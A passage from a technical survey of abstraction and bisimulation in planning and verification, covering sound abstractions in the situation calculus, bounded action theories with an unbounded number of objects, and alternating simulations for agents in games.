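Cui and colleagues apply the relations to theories by requiring every low-level model to have a related high-level model. They also require that whenever a high-level situation satisfies the high-level goal, the low-level situations paired with it satisfy the low-level goal.

| Every low-level model is related to a high-level model by | What carries over from a plan δ to its refinement m(δ) |
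|---|---|
| an m-back-simulation | some run reaches the goal |
| an m-simulation | no run is infinite under the constraint, and every run that finishes reaches the goal |
| one of each | all of the above |

Cui and colleagues call the high-level problem a weak sound abstraction if m-back-simulations exist, and a sound abstraction if both kinds of simulation exist. The two relations may differ and may lead to different high-level models. A weak sound abstraction carries over weak solutions, and a sound abstraction carries over strong ones.

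In the proof for strong solutions, the m-back-simulation turns a successful high-level run into a successful low-level run. If a low-level run finishes, the m-simulation gives a high-level run that finishes in a related situation. The goal holds in that situation, so it also holds at the low level. An infinite low-level run would have an infinite high-level counterpart, which a strong solution excludes.

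With an m-simulation alone, the refined plan might have no complete run at all, just as any specification simulates a robot that never moves.

Complete abstraction, the dual notion, starts from an arbitrary high-level model and transfers solutions from the low level to the high level. If an abstraction is both sound and complete, δ is a strong solution exactly when m(δ) is.

For the battery agent, a single relation works in both directions if clearablock is executable when n(A) > 0 and the battery level is at least 10. This relation pairs situations that have the same n(A) and the same battery level whenever the agent's hand is empty. The example is a good reason to let the levels have different objects and to allow high-level actions with several outcomes, but it does not justify giving up bisimulation.

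### A plan that can block

The two approaches give different results when how an agent carries out an action affects what happens later. Suppose an agent has to put a block into a narrow box. High-level action A lifts the block, and high-level action B puts it into the box. The agent can carry out A by gripping the block from above (a₁) or from the side (a₂). The program for B is a single action b, which the agent can execute only after a₁ because a gripper at the side of the block does not fit into the box. The agent cannot put the block down again.

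The high-level theory has a fluent Held, which translates to "held from above or held from the side". B is executable when Held is true, so the high-level theory guarantees that A followed by B puts the block into the box.

If we write each situation as the list of actions that led to it, these relations link the two models:

| Relation | Pairs |
|---|---|
| m-back-simulation | (start, start), (A, a₁), (AB, a₁b) |
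| m-simulation | the same three and (A, a₂) |

In the m-back-simulation, the low-level model can always match A with a₁, so the grip from the side never has to be considered. The m-simulation needs the pair (A, a₂) because a₂ is a complete run of the program for A. The pair is harmless there because no refinement can run after a₂, so there is nothing left to match.

An m-bisimulation would need to contain (A, a₂) for the same reason, but it would also have to match B from that pair, which it cannot do. Making B impossible after A in the high-level theory does not help, because then b after a₁ has no match. The two models therefore simulate each other without being bisimilar, like the robot that always delivers and the one that sometimes jams.

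The refined plan is (a₁ | a₂); b. It meets all three conditions for a strong solution, because it has no infinite run and its only complete run, a₁ followed by b, reaches the goal. But an agent that starts with a₂ gets stuck with the block in its gripper.

The difference also appears in the conditions a designer has to prove. The lifting agent fails Banihashemi and colleagues' requirement on preconditions after a₂, where Held is true and b is not executable.

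Cui, Kuang and Liu (2023), in *Automatic Verification for Soundness of Bounded QNP Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, worked out the corresponding conditions for the weaker relations. They define a relation R that holds between two low-level situations if both result from refining the same sequence of high-level actions. If an action's translated precondition is true in a situation, the action's program need only be executable in some situation R-related to that one. The lifting agent meets this condition because, although it cannot perform b after a₂, it could have done so after a₁, which also refines A.

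### The reply and what it is worth

In a later account of their framework, Banihashemi and colleagues responded that the one-way relations give interesting results about the existence of plans, but that they consider m-bisimulation simpler and more intuitive. With complete information and only one model at each level, they would expect the two models to be m-bisimilar. If information is incomplete but consistent between the levels, they say their definition of a sound abstraction seems sufficient for the results they want, though the question deserves more analysis. They also call the definition of a strong solution "rather weak", because a plan can meet it and still have runs that block.

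The lifting agent shows that the expectation about complete information can fail. Even if its low-level theory describes everything about the block and the box, no high-level model with these actions and fluents is m-bisimilar to it. Banihashemi and colleagues could reply that the high-level theory is bad because it implies that any lifted block can go into the box. A designer can repair it by removing a₂ from the program for A or by splitting A into two actions. After the first repair, A can no longer lift any blocks that can only be gripped from the side, even if they do not have to go into a box. The second repair makes the high-level theory describe grips, which it was meant to leave out.

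How much blocking matters depends on how the agent uses the plan. If it works out the whole low-level sequence before it moves, it will find a₁ followed by b, and the weaker relations are enough. If it chooses a refinement for each action as it goes, it needs the guarantee of m-bisimulation. Otherwise it may have to look many steps ahead, because the action that only works after a₁ could come ten actions later.

 

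In generalized planning, the second way of using a plan is more natural, since a general plan is supposed to save the agent from searching again for each new problem.

The case for bisimulation is even stronger if the agent does not control which refinement happens. Suppose the gripper sometimes slips, so that it tries to grip from above but grips from the side. Looking ahead no longer helps, and the plan sometimes fails even though it counts as a strong solution. Cui and colleagues' framework represents such accidents in the same way as the agent's own choices. For example, the program πη.unstack(x, y, η) treats the battery cost as a choice, although the block's weight determines it. The 2023 version of Banihashemi and colleagues' framework distinguishes accidents from choices.

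If Cui and colleagues added a fourth condition to the definition of a strong solution, that no run gets stuck, strong solutions would no longer carry over through the two one-way relations. The lifting agent is a counterexample. Under m-bisimulation, strong solutions would still carry over with respect to blocking between high-level actions, but neither m-bisimulation nor the one-way relations rule out an agent getting stuck inside the program for a single action.

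### Checking soundness with a solver

Cui, Kuang and Liu also built a program that checks whether an abstraction is sound. It uses Z3, a solver that decides whether logical formulas can be true together. It checks abstractions called bounded QNPs, in which the numeric variables are whole numbers that go up or down by exactly one.

The conditions for soundness are about runs of programs, so the checker first uses two extended forms of regression to turn them into formulas about a single situation. One produces a formula that is true in a situation exactly when some run of a program from there ends with a given fact true, and the other produces one that is true exactly when every run does. For the lifting agent, "some run of (a₁ | a₂); b exists" becomes "a₁ is executable and b would be executable after it, or a₂ is executable and b would be executable after it". Since b is never executable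 after a₂, this simplifies to "a₁ is executable". Counting and "somewhere above" need special methods, which Cui, Kuang and Liu developed.

They tried the checker on seven domains, five from the literature and two of their own. Within seconds, it confirmed that the abstraction was sound in all seven. People had written these abstractions by hand, so the experiment tests how well the checker verifies abstractions, not whether it can find them.

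The checker proves a condition that is sufficient for soundness but not necessary, so an abstraction that fails the check may still be sound. The condition leaves out several kinds of abstraction:

- Programs with loops, because the extended regression has no rule for them. A high-level action that clears a whole tower is an example.
- High-level actions with more than one outcome, such as clearablock on a limited battery.
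- Counters that change by more than one, such as the battery level.
- Abstractions in which a translated precondition can be true while the program cannot run. The lifting agent is an example.

The checker therefore cannot handle the 2021 battery agent, and the example in the 2023 paper is a tower without a battery. The last restriction also removes the difference between the two approaches. If preconditions and effects match in every situation and each high-level action has one outcome, a single relation works in both directions. The weaker relations accept more abstractions in theory, but every abstraction the checker approves also has the two-way match that these relations were meant not to require.

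### An automatic method that returns to bisimulation

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2025) construct the abstraction automatically in *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning with Baggable Types*. Their program takes one planning problem, puts interchangeable objects into the same "bag", and replaces each bag with a counter.

One of their examples is a robot with several grippers that moves balls between rooms. Two balls belong in the same bag if they have the same destination and the same current properties, for instance if both are white and in room 1. The method works for a type of object if two conditions hold:

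1. No fact or action involves two objects of that type.
2. The facts about the type fall into groups such that exactly one fact from each group is true of each object at any time. A ball, for example, is either in a room or in a gripper, and it is either white or black.

Balls and grippers meet both conditions. Rooms do not, because moving involves two rooms. The blocks in a tower also fail to meet them, because "x is on y" relates two blocks, so the method does not cover the agent that clears A.

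Simple counters can depend on each other. If two counters record how many white and black balls the grippers are holding, and two others record how many high-energy and low-energy grippers are holding a ball, the first two must have the same total as the second two. A QNP cannot express this constraint, so a planner would consider impossible states. Dong and colleagues therefore count pairs of a ball and the gripper holding it, with one counter for each combination of colour and energy. These four counters can vary independently.

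They prove that the abstraction is sound and complete if every action changes each counter by at most one. The result holds for all problems with the same bags as the original, whatever their sizes.

Dong and colleagues build on the framework of Cui, Liu and Luo, but define a sound abstraction using m-bisimulation. Every low-level model must be m-bisimilar to a high-level model, and related situations must agree on whether the goal is true. They require only an m-simulation for a complete abstraction, and do not define that term. But their completeness proof constructs an m-bisimulation, so the stronger relation holds in both cases.

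The method can require bisimulation without any drawback because it only groups like objects in the same bag. An abstract action takes an arbitrary object from a bag, and the choice makes no difference later. The lifting agent's choice between its two grips does make a difference later. The method also relates levels with different objects, so a framework can keep bisimulation without requiring the levels to share objects.

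The abstraction is fast. In one domain, whose problems had 283 million possible actions on average, it took under seven seconds per problem. Solving the abstract problems is harder. Planning with counters that change by one is undecidable, so no solver can settle every case, and Dong and colleagues' solver solved problems in only three of nine domains within 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. Where it succeeded, one general plan could cover problems of different sizes. Two gripper problems with 7 and 22 balls and grippers had the same abstraction with six actions, and the solver needed about 0.02 seconds for each.

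### What "sound abstraction" means

In *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Cui, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the terms again, using "m-simulation" for what the 2021 paper called m-back-simulation, the relation in which the low level matches the high level. They also dropped the conditions on infinite runs. They call an abstraction sound if this relation exists and related situations agree on the goal. By the 2021 theorems, a relation in this direction alone guarantees only that weak solutions carry over.

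Four language models wrote QNP abstractions for seven domains, and a program tested each abstraction on training problems and reported errors to the model. With this feedback, some models produced useful abstractions in most domains. To test whether a high-level plan has a refinement, the program tries one low-level action after another and backtracks when it gets stuck. An m-bisimulation would make backtracking between high-level actions unnecessary. The test covers only the training problems, so it does not guarantee that the plan works for the rest of the family.

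In model checking, "sound" usually means that whatever holds in the abstract system also holds in the concrete one. Universal properties carry over in this way if the abstract system simulates the concrete one, as the two-state traffic light does. Cui, Xia and colleagues require simulation in the opposite direction. The lifting agent and the two altered versions of the delivery agent's high-level theory show how the two meanings of "sound" differ.

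| Meaning of "sound" | Lifting agent | Delivery agent, priority rule left out | Delivery agent, route C forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking: the high level simulates the low level | sound | sound | not sound |
| Banihashemi and colleagues, Dong and colleagues: m-bisimulation | not sound | not sound | not sound |
| Cui, Liu and Luo: one relation in each direction | sound | not sound | not sound |
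| Cui, Xia and colleagues: the low level matches the high level | sound | not sound | sound |

Reading "sound" in the wrong sense leads to wrong conclusions. The theory without the priority rule is sound in the model-checking sense, but a planner that relies on it may choose a plan that the agent cannot finish. The theory without route C is sound in the sense of 2026, but an engineer who takes "sound" in the model-checking sense may conclude that a possible delivery is impossible.

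## Agents that handle an unbounded number of objects

The tower that the battery agent clears can have any height, but no new blocks arrive while the agent works. A warehouse robot keeps receiving new parcels. Each parcel number leads to a different state, so the robot has infinitely many states, and a single type of action, the arrival of a parcel, has infinitely many outcomes. A model checker that explores the states one by one would never finish.

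In *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services*, Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues (2012) proved that no algorithm can decide, for all processes that update a database with values from outside, even whether a simple fact holds in every reachable state. In *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2015) found a condition that makes verification possible. A robot may meet any number of parcels over time, as long as only a limited number matter at any one moment. The infinite system is then bisimilar to a finite one, which a model checker can use instead.

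### Bounded action theories

A basic action theory is bounded by b if, in every situation the agent can reach by executable actions, each fluent holds for at most b combinations of objects. The main example of De Giacomo and colleagues is a warehouse with a shipping dock and some storage places, each with room for one parcel. We use one dock and one shelf, so at most two parcels are present. At(x, l, s) means that parcel x is in place l, and the precondition axioms are

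Poss(arrive(x), s) ≡ ¬∃y At(y, dock, s) ∧ ¬∃l At(x, l, s)

Poss(move(x, l, l′), s) ≡ At(x, l, s) ∧ IsLoc(l′) ∧ ¬∃y At(y, l′, s)

Poss(ship(x), s) ≡ At(x, dock, s).

A parcel can arrive if the dock is free and the parcel is not already in the warehouse. The robot can move a parcel to a free place, and parcels leave from the dock. The theory is bounded by 2, although infinitely many parcels can pass through.

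Many theories are bounded because they describe something with limited capacity. A designer can also impose a bound by forbidding any action that would exceed it, as when a phone can't take a photo because its memory is full. The theory then needs actions that free up space, such as deleting a photo, or the agent may get stuck. The designer can also let facts fade, so that a robot forgets where an object is after a fixed number of actions unless it sees or moves the object again.

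De Giacomo and colleagues can also decide whether a theory is bounded by a given b, provided that its initial situation is. They build a copy of the theory in which the agent can do nothing more once it reaches a situation where some next action would exceed b. The copy is always bounded, so their method can check it, and the original theory is bounded by b exactly when the copy never reaches such a situation. Finding out whether any bound exists is harder, and Bagheri Hariri and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide this for their database processes.

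### Building the finite system

An object is present in a situation if some fluent holds for it there. Objects that the axioms name, such as the dock and the shelf, always count as present. The construction works as follows:

1. Start with a single state that has the facts of the initial situation.
2. Pick a state whose moves are not yet known. Set aside some objects that are not present in it, as many as the longest list of action parameters, and prefer objects that the system already uses elsewhere.
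3. Try every action with every choice of parameters from the present objects and the ones set aside. If the action is executable, compute the resulting facts from the successor state axioms.
4. If the result matches an existing state up to a renaming that leaves every object present before the action unchanged, add a move to that state. Otherwise add a new state.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the moves of every state are known.

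In the empty warehouse, the procedure sets aside three objects, 1, 2 and 3, because move has three parameters. Their arrivals lead to states that differ only in the parcel's name, so step 4 keeps only one of these states. The finished system has four states.

| State | At the dock | On the shelf | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | nothing | nothing | 1 arrives → Docked |
| Docked | 1 | nothing | ship 1 → Empty; move 1 → Stored |
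| Stored | nothing | 1 | move 1 → Docked; 2 arrives → Full |
| Full | 2 | 1 | ship 2 → Stored |

Suppose parcel 501 arrives at the real warehouse and goes on the shelf, and then parcels 502 to 600 arrive and leave one at a time. In the finite system, 1 stands for parcel 501 and 2 stands for each of the other 99 in turn.

The procedure always stops because it reuses names. If no state contains more than b′ objects and no action has more than N parameters, the whole system uses at most 2b′ + N objects, which can form only finitely many states. In general, b′ is b times the total number of argument places across all fluents, plus the number of named objects. Counting IsLoc as a fluent, the warehouse has b′ = 2·2 + 2·1 + 2 = 8 and N = 3, so the limit is 19 objects. The finished system uses only four: the dock, the shelf and two parcels.

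The finite system is bisimilar to the infinite one because the axioms treat all absent parcels alike. If 501 can arrive, so can 502, and the resulting states differ only in the number. An action can bring in only objects that are among its parameters. If shipping one parcel made an absent parcel appear on the shelf, it would make all the infinitely many absent parcels appear, and the theory would not be bounded. To copy a move of the real warehouse, the finite system therefore only has to translate the names of the parcels already present and use a free name for a new one. The real warehouse can copy the moves of the finite system in the same way.

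*First-order μ-calculus over generic transition systems and applications to the situation calculus* (Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) calls systems "generic" if their behaviour does not depend on the names of objects in this way. Theories that rely on a built-in relation between objects, such as the order of the numbers, can fail to be generic. For example, if the robot always had to ship the parcel with the lowest number first, 501 and 502 would no longer be interchangeable.

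The procedure needs only the theory and its initial facts, whereas in the framework of Banihashemi and colleagues a designer writes the abstract theory and the refinement mapping.

### The theorem and its cost

The properties are formulas of μL_p, a first-order version of the μ-calculus. These formulas can describe each situation in first-order logic, and a variable can refer to the same object across situations as long as that object stays present. For example, μL_p can express "whatever has happened so far, the warehouse can still be emptied" and "every parcel in the warehouse can eventually leave". Both properties combine "every" with "some", and both hold in the four-state system, so they also hold in the infinite warehouse.

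De Giacomo and colleagues proved that if a theory is bounded, has infinitely many objects and completely describes its initial situation, then an algorithm can decide whether any given closed formula of μL_p (one with no free variables) follows from it. The result extends to incomplete initial information, because a bounded number of objects can form only finitely many initial situations up to renaming, and checking one model for each is enough. If the warehouse may start with any parcels, at most one in each place, there are four cases to check.

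The problem is EXPTIME-complete, which means that it can be solved in exponential time and is as hard as any problem that can. Some of those problems provably need exponential time, so this one does too in the worst case. The exponent grows with the bound b, assuming that the number of objects in a situation dominates the size of the theory and that fluents have a limited number of arguments. A stock of m names can form exponentially many states, and replacing "for every parcel" with a list of all the names can make the formula exponentially longer. De Giacomo and colleagues prove the lower bound by describing a kind of Turing machine with limited tape as a bounded theory.

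The theorem covers everything the axioms allow the agent to do, but not an agent that follows a particular Golog program, because a property can hold for all runs of the program without holding for all runs of the theory. De Giacomo and colleagues leave the extension to programs for future work and note that the part of the program still to run would also have to be bounded.

### Keeping track of individual parcels

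Step 4 allows only renamings that leave the objects already present unchanged. To see why, suppose the robot can also swap the two parcels in a full warehouse, turning "2 at the dock, 1 on the shelf" into "1 at the dock, 2 on the shelf". The two states differ only in names. If we merged them, the swap would become a move from Full to itself that leaves both parcels where they are.

The merged system still matches the real warehouse step by step if we compare the contents afresh at each state, up to renaming. It therefore gives the right answer for properties that do not follow an individual parcel, such as "the warehouse can always be emptied". But it gives the wrong answer for this one:

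A G (both places are full → ∃x (At(x, shelf) ∧ E X At(x, dock))).

In words, whenever the warehouse is full, the parcel on the shelf can be at the dock one step later. This is true in the real warehouse, where the robot can swap the parcels, but false in the merged system.

The actual procedure does not allow the merger because parcels 1 and 2 are both present before the swap. It adds a second full state, from which shipping parcel 1 leaves parcel 2 on the shelf. The result has seven states: the empty one, two with a parcel at the dock, two with a parcel on the shelf, and two full ones. "1 on the shelf" and "2 on the shelf" are bisimilar, but the system has to keep them separate because moving into one means a different parcel has left than moving into the other.

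The theorem uses a relation called a persistence-preserving bisimulation. It consists of triples (q, h, r), where q and r are states of the two systems and h pairs every object present in q with an object present in r so that all facts agree. For every move from q to some q′, there must be a move from r to some r′ and a one-to-one pairing h′ of all the objects present before or after the move. This pairing must agree with h on the objects present before the move, and its restriction to the objects present afterwards must form a triple in the relation with q′ and r′. The same condition applies to the moves of r. In the matching game, the defender keeps a list of paired parcels and can cross off a pair only when its parcels have left.

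### Parcels that leave and come back

μL_p cannot refer to a parcel after it has left, so the logic cannot express "a parcel that has been shipped can come back". For some cases, De Giacomo and colleagues suggest adding a fluent that serves as a register. If the robot stores a parcel's number in the register before shipping it, the parcel still counts as present, and a formula can test whether the parcel in the register can return. The register increases the number of objects in a state and so the size of the finite system.

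Another approach is to use a richer property language. In μL_a, a variable can refer to any object that was present when the formula introduced the variable, even after that object has left. The corresponding relation is a history-preserving bisimulation, in which the defender may never remove a pair from the list of matched objects.

The four-state system no longer passes this test. Suppose parcel 501 arrives and leaves, and then 502 arrives. The defender has already paired 501 with 1, so 502 needs a different partner, but from Empty only 1 can arrive. The formula "three different parcels pass through the warehouse on some run" therefore holds for the real warehouse but fails for the four-state system, which has only two parcel names. Adding names does not help, because in any finite system with n objects, the formula that requires n + 1 different parcels fails in the same way. So no finite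 system is correct for all formulas of μL_a.

A finite system can be correct for all of μL_a if each run meets only a limited number of objects. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues proved this for database processes whose external services always return the same result for the same input. For example, a finite model of a warehouse that closes after its tenth arrival needs only ten parcel names, even though the real parcels can be any of infinitely many.

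Even this warehouse has no finite system that is correct for the unrestricted language μL, in which variables can refer to objects that have not appeared yet. For example, μL can express "there are eleven different parcels, each of which can arrive on some run". This is true of the real warehouse, because the eleven parcels can arrive on different runs, but it is false in a system with ten parcel names. Any larger finite system gets a similar formula wrong, with a larger number in place of eleven.

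No single finite system works for all formulas, but Calvanese and colleagues showed that for bounded generic systems there is one that works for all formulas of μL with a given set of variables. A formula with k variables can refer to at most k objects at once, so with enough spare names, a new object can always be given a name that no variable refers to. To check a formula, the algorithm first reads its variables and then builds the finite system.

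| What a variable can refer to | Finite system for a bounded theory |
|---|---|
| Objects as long as they stay present (μL_p) | one for all formulas |
| Objects once present, even after they leave (μL_a) | one for each set of variables |
| Any object (μL) | one for each set of variables |

They also proved that persistence-preserving and history-preserving bisimilarity coincide for generic systems with infinitely many objects. When a parcel returns in one infinite warehouse, the defender can bring back the parcel previously matched with it in the other. When a new parcel arrives, the defender can choose one that has never appeared. The two relations differ only when one of the systems has a limited number of names.

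These results corrected an earlier claim by Bagheri Hariri and colleagues that checking μL_a is undecidable even when every state is bounded. Their argument relied on first-order LTL, a language for properties of single runs, which is undecidable on such systems if its variables can refer to objects across states. Without objects, the μ-calculus can express everything that LTL can, and researchers had assumed the same of the first-order versions. Calvanese and colleagues showed that μL is decidable on these systems and first-order LTL is not, so the assumption must be false.

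### What a one-way abstraction would prove

In the version where the robot cannot swap parcels, a system that records only the shelf is enough if we require the abstract system to simulate the warehouse but don't require the warehouse to match the abstract system's moves. This system has two states, "shelf empty" and "1 on the shelf", and each has a move to itself and to the other.

Universal properties still carry over from the two-state system to the warehouse, including those that track a parcel from one state to the next. For example, no single step in the two-state system replaces the parcel on the shelf with a different one, so no single step in the warehouse does either.

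Properties that mention what the robot can do no longer carry over. In the two-state system, whenever there is a parcel on the shelf, the robot can clear the shelf in one step. In the real warehouse, it can't do this when the dock is full, because it has to ship the parcel at the dock first. In the four-state system, as in the real warehouse, clearing the shelf can take two steps.

Simulation in the other direction alone has the opposite strengths. The warehouse can match every move of a system in which the robot never uses the shelf. A parcel can arrive and leave again in that system, so it can do the same in the warehouse. But "the shelf is always empty" is true in that system and false in the warehouse.

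One-way abstractions remain useful when the number of objects has no bound. If a storage yard has unlimited room, the construction of De Giacomo and colleagues does not apply, but a two-state system that records only whether a parcel is at the dock still simulates the yard. We can use it to prove, for example, that a parcel at the dock has to leave before another can take its place. However, someone has to find a suitable abstraction for each property, and no automatic search can succeed for every true safety property, because the general problem is undecidable.

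## Agents that face an opponent or an uncooperative environment

The moves of the finite warehouse include both the robot's actions and arrivals, which the robot does not control. A transition system treats both kinds of move alike. This is a problem when an agent has to reach a goal whatever the customers, a rival or the weather do.

Two systems each model a coin. Both begin in Start, with one move to Heads and one to Tails, where the coin stays, and all moves have the same label. In the first system, the agent places the coin with whichever side up it chooses. In the second, the agent tosses the coin and the environment determines which side lands up. Pairing the states by name gives a bisimulation, so the systems agree on every CTL\* formula, including E X heads. But the agent can guarantee heads only in the first system. CTL\* cannot express this difference because its only path quantifiers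 are "every run" and "some run".

If we label each move with the agent's action, the two systems are no longer bisimilar, because "toss" does not match "place heads". However, labels also separate agents that have the same powers but different names for their actions.

### Matching choices instead of moves

In *Alternating Refinement Relations*, Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (1998) compare what agents can bring about. In each state of their systems, every agent chooses one set of possible next states from a given list, and the system moves to the only state that belongs to all the chosen sets.

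| | Agent chooses from | Environment chooses from |
|---|---|---|
| Placed coin | {Heads}, {Tails} | {Heads, Tails} |
| Tossed coin | {Heads, Tails} | {Heads}, {Tails} |

Let A be a coalition, meaning any group of agents. A relation R between the states of systems S and S′ is an alternating simulation for A if every pair (s, s′) in R meets two conditions:

1. The two states agree on the facts.
2. For every joint choice of A in s there is a joint choice of A in s′ such that, for every joint choice of the remaining agents in s′, those agents have a joint choice in s that leads to a pair of next states in R.

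If R pairs the initial states, A can bring about in S′ everything it can bring about in S. Each round of the matching game now has four steps. The challenger chooses A's move in S, and the defender chooses A's move in S′. The challenger then chooses everyone else's moves in S′, and the defender chooses everyone else's moves in S.

The tossed coin does not simulate the placed coin for the agent. The challenger places heads, the defender can only toss, and the challenger makes the toss come up tails, so the defender loses. The defender wins when the placed coin has to simulate the tossed coin, because after the challenger tosses, the defender places heads and then makes the toss come up heads.

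The definition reduces to ordinary simulation of S by S′ if A contains all the agents, and to simulation of S′ by S if A is empty. An alternating bisimulation for A is a relation that is an alternating simulation for A in both directions. As with ordinary bisimulation, this is stronger than having a separate alternating simulation in each direction.

### Strategic properties

Alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, replaces the quantifiers of CTL with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in A have strategies that make ψ true whatever the other agents do. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X heads is true of the placed coin and false of the tossed one. If A is empty, the quantifier means "on every run", and if A contains all the agents, it means "on some run". ATL\* extends ATL in the way that CTL\* extends CTL.

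Alur and colleagues considered the ATL\* formulas that mention no coalition except A and have "not" only in front of single facts. They proved that S′ simulates S for A exactly when S′ satisfies every such formula that S satisfies. The proof copies A's strategy from S to S′ one choice at a time. Every run the copy allows in S′ has a counterpart that the original allows in S, so the copy guarantees every goal that the original guarantees. Systems that are bisimilar for A also agree on formulas that mention no other coalition and have "not" in any position.

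A bisimulation for one coalition does not guarantee that other coalitions can ensure the same results in both systems. Suppose that in one system the agent and the environment each choose a side of a coin at the same moment, and the only recorded fact is whether the sides match. In a second system, the environment alone decides between "match" and "no match". The agent can ensure neither result in either system, and the systems are bisimilar for the agent. But the environment can ensure a match only in the second system.

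We also cannot infer what a team can ensure from what each member can ensure alone. Suppose that in one system two robots each show a coin, and in another a referee decides whether the coins match. Neither robot alone can ensure a match in either system, but together they can in the first.

Alternating simulation is not much harder to check than ordinary simulation. The same procedure removes unmatched pairs until nothing changes, but it tests each pair against the second condition. Alur and colleagues proved that checking either alternating relation is PTIME-complete, so it takes polynomial time and is as hard as any problem that does. They also studied a weaker relation that compares the sets of traces a coalition can enforce. Checking it is EXPTIME-complete, whereas comparing ordinary traces is PSPACE-complete.

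### An agent's action and the environment's reaction

In their 2023 framework, Banihashemi and colleagues keep the labels but divide each one into two parts. In drive(o, d, r), the agent chooses to drive from o to d, and the environment chooses the reaction r. Whether the agent may drive must not depend on r, and whenever it may drive, at least one reaction must be possible.

In one example, a car has to get from location 11 to location 13. Any drive can end with a flat tyre, and a car with a flat tyre cannot drive on. The short route goes through 12, which has no spare tyre, while the long route goes through 21, 31 and 22, which each have one.

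A weak plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal if the environment cooperates, such as driving to 12 and then to 13. A strong plan is a strategy that reaches the goal however the environment reacts. Here the agent can take the long way and mend any flat tyre where it happens. Under the published strategy, the agent drives only to places with a spare and would wait at 22 forever, so the strategy needs an exception for the destination. A strong plan cannot get stuck, unlike a strong solution in the sense of Cui, Liu and Luo.

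The high-level theory has one action for driving and, if possible, mending the tyre.

| What happens | Low-level actions | High-level reaction |
|---|---|---|
| The tyre holds | drive | no flat |
| The tyre fails and there is a spare | drive, fix | flat, fixed |
| The tyre fails and there is no spare | drive | flat |

The refinement mapping now gives two programs for each high-level action. The agent program specifies what the agent does, which here is to drive and then fix the tyre if it is flat and there is a spare. The system program takes the high-level reaction as an extra argument and ends by testing that the outcome fits that reaction.

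A consistency condition requires that, after any refinement of earlier high-level actions, the agent program can end in exactly the situations in which the system program can end for some reaction. If the designer forgot the reaction "flat", the condition would fail, because a car stranded at 12 would match no high-level reaction.

The conditions for m-bisimulation stay the same and apply to complete actions with their reactions. If two models are m-bisimilar and the mapping is consistent, every high-level weak plan can be refined into a low-level weak plan.

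Strong plans need one more condition, because m-bisimulation compares only completed runs. Suppose the designer leaves flat tyres out of the high-level theory and refines driving as "drive, then test that the tyre is intact". Every completed run ends with an intact tyre, so the two models can be m-bisimilar. Going through 12 is then a strong plan at the high level, but at the low level the tyre may fail on the way to 12, and the agent can never finish the program.

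The remedy is to require, as in the example of the delivery agent's route with the yard, that the agent can choose its actions in a way that is certain to finish the program. Here, the program must finish whatever the environment does. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that if the agent then has a strong plan at the high level, some refinement of it is a strong plan at the low level. The agent follows the high-level strategy one action at a time and completes the program for each action. By the consistency condition, the outcome corresponds to some high-level reaction of the environment, and the strategy covers every such reaction.

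The converse fails. Suppose the high-level theory describes a tossed coin, with the reactions "heads" and "tails", and the low-level program lets the agent place the coin with either side up. All the conditions hold, because a reaction only has to fit the outcome, even if the environment didn't cause it. The low-level agent can therefore ensure heads, although the high-level theory implies that it cannot.

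### Several agents moving at once

*Abstraction of Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Lespérance, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) extends the framework to games in which all agents move at the same time. The theory has a single action, tick, whose arguments are all the agents' moves, and the mapping turns each high-level move into a program of low-level moves.

In their example, a dispatcher assigns broken items to two repair robots, and a shipper sends the repaired items back. At the low level, repairing consists of diagnosing and fixing, and shipping consists of packing and dropping off. Assigning an item takes only one low-level move, so the dispatcher then waits for one move. Each high-level move therefore takes two low-level moves, and all agents start and finish together. Otherwise, some low-level situations would fall in the middle of one agent's high-level move and at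 the end of another's, which would make a bisimulation very hard to establish. Agents whose moves differ in length can instead signal when they are done and wait for the others.

The properties are expressed in a first-order version of ATL with fixed points. For example, the dispatcher and the first repair robot can ensure that some item is eventually repaired, whatever the second robot, the shipper and the customers do. Lespérance and colleagues show this at the high level and transfer the result to the low level, where "next" means "after the current high-level moves are complete". They again require that every agent can always complete its high-level moves.

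The theorem is stated for all formulas of the logic, but its proof handles "not" as if properties also carried over from the low level to the high level, which they need not do. For example, in a game where two players show coins at the same moment, each high-level move can be refined into two low-level moves, so that the first player shows a coin and then waits, while the second waits and then shows a coin. The mapping can meet all the conditions. The second player cannot ensure a match at the high level, but can always do so at the low level by seeing the first coin before choosing. The theorem can therefore be relied on for what a coalition can do, but not for what it cannot do.

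### Agents that cannot tell some states apart

In all these systems, every agent knows the current state. Suppose instead that the environment tosses a coin under a cup and the agent guesses which side is up. In the fair game, the agent wins if the guess is right, while in the rigged game, guessing "heads" always wins. The recorded facts include whether the agent has won but not which side is up.

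In both games, exactly one of the two guesses wins in each state after the toss. Pairing each of these states in one game with both in the other therefore gives an alternating bisimulation for the agent. But an agent that cannot see the coin can ensure a win only in the rigged game, because in the fair game the winning guess depends on how the coin landed.

Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022) define a relation for such agents in *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*. Each agent has pairs of states that it cannot tell apart, and its strategy must be uniform, meaning that it acts the same way in both states of a pair. Its action may depend only on the current state, so any memory it has must be part of that state.

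For a coalition A, the common-knowledge neighbourhood of a state contains every state that a chain of such pairs connects to it, where each pair belongs to some member of A. A relation R between S and S′ is a simulation for A if every pair (s, s′) in R meets the first three conditions below and R as a whole meets the fourth:

1. The two states agree on the facts.
2. If a member of A cannot tell s′ from t′, then there is a state t that this member cannot tell from s, with (t, t′) in R.
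3. Every uniform strategy of A on the neighbourhood of s has a matching uniform strategy on the neighbourhood of s′. Whatever outcome the matching strategy allows in S′, the original allows a related outcome in S. The same matching strategy must work for all related pairs in the two neighbourhoods.
4. If two states of S are related to the same state of S′, they lie in the same neighbourhood.

A bisimulation requires the conditions to hold in both directions. The two guessing games violate the third condition because "guess heads" wins throughout the neighbourhood in the rigged game, while every uniform strategy in the fair game loses in one of the two states.

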